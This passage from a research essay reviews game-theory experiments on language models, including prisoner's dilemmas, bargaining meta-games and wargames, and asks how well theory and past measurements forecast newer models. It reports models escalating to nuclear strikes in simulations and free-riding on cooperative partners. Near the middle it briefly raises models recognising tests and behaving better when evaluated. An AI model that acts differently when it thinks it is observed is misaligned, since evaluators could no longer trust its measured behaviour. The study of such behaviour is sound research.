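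The models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43% of escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

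*GT-HarmBench* covers a wider range of conflicts, with 1,535 short stories based on a catalog of AI risks. Each story is a simple two-player game in which a model plays both sides. The 15 models tested reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time on average.

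These scores changed much less, by 1.6 percentage points overall, when the researchers repeated the tests. But each game lasted a single move, and GPT-5.1 both wrote the stories and checked their quality, so other models might score differently on stories from another source.

Most of these experiments score each model separately, but how well a negotiator does depends on its counterpart. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game, or meta-game. Nine language-model variants and some simpler programs negotiated over how to divide items that each side valued differently. The researchers used the payoffs from these pairings to estimate which mix of negotiators would be an equilibrium.

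Suppose, for example, that two copies of model A earn 6 each when they meet, and two copies of model B earn 3 each. When A meets B, A earns 4 and B earns 7. If everyone uses A, a user gains by switching to B, and if everyone uses B, a user gains by switching to A. The equilibrium is an even mix in which both models average 5, although everyone would earn 6 if they all used A.

In the real experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total payoff and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so the ranking probably depends partly on what users tell their agents.

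### Changes from one generation to the next

Affonso tested several generations of the same companies' models on the same games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models all stayed between 69.0% and 71.5%, but they span only two closely related versions.

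Strategic skill varied much less: models from every company coordinated with their partners about equally well and reasoned to a similar depth about what others would do. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the collapse in cooperation may be limited to OpenAI's small models. But comparisons across sizes are unreliable because the largest models faced only fixed strategies, while the small ones also played each other.

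*GT-HarmBench* includes three OpenAI models of different ages. The table gives the percentage of games in which each reached the best total outcome.

| Game | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 79 | 44 | 59 |
| Stag hunt | 72 | 55 | 31 |
| Coordination | 66 | 84 | 81 |
| Chicken | 88 | 89 | 91 |

Repeating the tests typically moved these scores by 1 to 8 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, play moved toward the theoretical prediction of mutual defection and then partly back. In the stag hunt, each player can take a safe option or a riskier one that pays more if both choose it. GPT-5.2 chose the riskier option much less often than GPT-4o did. Because the game has an equilibrium at each option, with both players choosing it, this change is not a move toward or away from equilibrium. Behavior in Chicken, where a clash is disastrous, hardly changed.

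A tendency to escalate has also persisted across three sets of models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated, and similar results by Xu and colleagues for 12 newer models. The models Payne tested, which are newer still, readily used battlefield nuclear weapons. These results agree only loosely, because "escalation" covers very different actions in different simulations.

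Payne also sees striking parallels between how the models behaved in the crises and how an earlier generation played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were trusting and Claude was flexible. Other experiments don't fit these descriptions well. GPT-5 Mini almost always defected in Affonso's games, and Claude was the most cooperative model in *GT-HarmBench* but used battlefield nuclear weapons most often in Payne's crisis games. The kind of game seems to matter at least as much as which company made the model.

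### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may behave more as game theory predicts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o in repeated public-goods games, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player keeps more by holding back. GPT-4o cooperated much more, and all-GPT-4o groups earned more than all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less.

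Google's reasoning model was also less cooperative than its non-reasoning counterpart. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar split in public-goods games where players could join an institution that punishes free riders. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than non-reasoning models, which almost never did, and joined the institution less often.

Later work complicates this. *CoopEval* (2026) found that some non-reasoning models also fail to cooperate when nothing encourages them to. In Affonso's games, turning on extended thinking made almost no difference to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5's two versions scored 39.3% and 39.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

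These results may not conflict. Affonso's comparisons mostly show the effect of letting one model think for longer, while o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training. That difference could have made o1 less cooperative even if thinking longer has little effect by itself. If so, a researcher forecasting the next model's behavior should focus more on how its developer rewarded it in training than on how long it thinks.

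Competition between models could also change which behavior is common. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had models write strategies for three social dilemmas and then let more successful strategies spread. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and all the agents did badly. Measurements of a cooperative model could therefore stay accurate but become less representative of the agents people use.

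### Rates, causes and test methods

Of the kinds of findings that experiments produce, measured rates go out of date fastest. GPT-4.1 Mini's cooperation rate was 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini's was 6.3%, so the older figure would have been a very poor estimate for the newer model.

Causal findings about training are more likely to hold for later models, because they describe the effect of something a developer does rather than the behavior of one model. One example is the finding that reasoning training makes models less cooperative. Researchers saw this pattern in more than one company's models, though not in all the later tests. Another example comes from a policy brief on the same kind of wargame by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The most escalatory of its five models was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.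 That comparison depends on one unusual model, so it is more a reason to run a controlled experiment than a finding to rely on. Hunter and colleagues have stronger evidence that cooperation training makes models more punitive, because they changed the training themselves.

Test methods probably last longest. Anyone can run Affonso's 38 games on a new model, and adding a model to Smithline and colleagues' meta-game means pairing it with the others and looking for the equilibrium again. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether an agent cooperates because of the incentives or out of habit. It changes the size of a shared risk, checks whether the agent picks options that are never worthwhile, and compares the agent's play with the exact best response to a fixed partner, none of which requires the agent to be a language model.

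Test methods can still become less reliable on newer models. A later model may have read about a published game during training, or may behave better because it recognizes a test. *GT-HarmBench* examined the written reasoning of ten models and found signs of test recognition in only 0.34% of samples on average, but a model might recognize a test without writing that down. Comparing generations also requires testing the older model while it is still available. Google and xAI withdrew two of the 15 models in the study before the researchers could repeat the tests.

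The four-world calculation set *a*, the share of results that apply to later systems, at 0.5 for experiments if transformative AI comes soon and descends from language models. Suppose this 0.5 is the average of 0.1 for rates, 0.5 for causal findings and 0.9 for test methods. A year spent only on measuring rates is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the same as a year of theory in that world, while a year spent on test methods is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the kind of experiment can matter as much as the choice between experiments and theory.

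### Where theory fits the models

Theory has done best at predicting how behavior changes when the situation changes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, but both did better under peace than under mutual attack. Chupilkin then changed one condition at a time.

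| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Players can send messages | 42.5% |

Averaged over all four versions of the game, the war rate ranged from 32.5% for Claude Sonnet to 96.3% for GPT-5, but changing the game shifted the rate in the same direction across models. Sonnet never went to war in the basic game but always did when it knew the number of rounds. Game theorists predict this by backward induction. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so both sides should attack then. That leaves no future peace to protect in the round before, so both should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

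The prediction failed in Affonso's ten-round games, where Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds even though the models also knew the length. The rules may explain the difference, since an attack ended Chupilkin's game while Affonso's players kept playing after a defection. Google's models went from fitting one theory to fitting another. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly defected throughout, as backward induction implies. The newer Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which fits a theory that players build a reputation and exploit it at the end.

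Cooperating in the last round also isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that values fairness can do it without being inconsistent, so a theorist could keep the idealized bargainer and change its preferences. Inconsistency is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *GT-HarmBench*'s coordination games, where the two sides only need to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered models' scores by an average of 10.5 points. Order shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner that decides by what the options mean. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so the effect seems to shrink as models improve.

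Bargaining skill is improving too, though unevenly. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business-school students in realistic negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and sellers with private information reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers who update their beliefs correctly, and they lost about a third of the possible gains when delay was costly. How far they fell short depended heavily on the model's capability.

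Today's models often fail to use what they learn about each other. All 13 agents in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) captured less of the available gains when the other side gave informative cues than when it hid them, and the leading models' beliefs about their counterparts didn't improve over ten rounds. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could state what the other side wanted but didn't use this to trade concessions over several turns. This is a problem for theories in which agents must observe each other's plans and respond to them, such as theories of renegotiation programs.

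*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents created larger joint gains but also took more from weaker ones, so greater capability doesn't make everyone better off. Extra reasoning time didn't reliably help. An idealized bargainer would also exploit a weaker opponent, so as models become more capable, theory may become a better guide to their behavior while they become more dangerous to bargain with.

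Two *GT-HarmBench* results bear directly on commitment. Crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 26% when players could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could make binding contracts. The models were responding sensibly to a badly designed promise. A model told that the other player would swerve often went straight, which is the best reply, but the other player could reason the same way and go straight too.

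In Payne's crisis games, no model made a concession, even a symbolic one, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. These results don't fit the expectation that parties will find a deal both prefer to war. But every game had a winner, so the models may have had little incentive to compromise.

### Forecasting the next generation

Affonso's data allow a rough test of how two simple forecasts would have done. The first is that each new model will cooperate as often as its predecessor in the same product line. The second, based on backward induction, is that models will never cooperate. The table gives rates in percent and errors in percentage points.

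| New model | Previous model's rate | New model's rate | Error of "no change" | Error of "always defects" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.5 | 6.3 | 32.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 15.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 28.5 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 56.8 | 28.3 | 56.8 |
| Average | | | 21.2 | 26.3 |

Neither forecaster does well. Someone who ignored AI and guessed 37% every time, which Affonso gives as the human average in one-round games, would have had an average error of 19.2 points. If we add Anthropic's updates from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the average error of "no change" falls below 16 points, while that of "always defects" rises to about 39 and that of guessing the human average to about 23. Old measurements were useful for predicting Anthropic's new models and nearly useless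 for the other companies', and nobody could have known from a single generation which companies' measurements would stay useful.

A better study would collect the forecasts before the new model exists. Researchers would measure current models from several companies and publish the test plan, but keep some scenarios private so that later models can't train on them. Theorists would forecast the next generation's behavior from the rules and payoffs alone, while experimenters would make their forecasts after also seeing the current models' results. A third group would include both theorists and experimenters, to test whether combining their knowledge improves the forecasts. All three groups would have to be more accurate than the "no change" forecast.

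The questions should cover effects as well as rates. Forecasters could say whether a longer delay will make models more likely to lock in a 60% demand, and how sure they are. Under a standard scoring rule, someone who gives this a 90% chance gets a penalty of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. They could also predict whether training the new model to cooperate will again make it more punitive, though testing this would require a company to allow fine-tuning. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest using several wordings, random answer orders and repeated runs, so that noise doesn't affect forecasters' scores.

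If the experimenters won on rates, that would suggest that even simple measurements carry over to later models. If the theorists did as well without seeing any data, that would favor theory, at least for that kind of question. Given Chupilkin's and Affonso's results, it seems quite likely that the theorists would win on the effects of changing the situation and lose on everything else. In that case, a researcher would do best to take the direction of an effect from theory and measure its size on each new model.

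Researchers could score the first forecasts within months, since new models come out often. But a forecast that works for the next model may fail for the one after it. Scoring the original forecasts again on later generations would show how quickly the errors grow. That rate matters most to people who expect many more generations before transformative AI.
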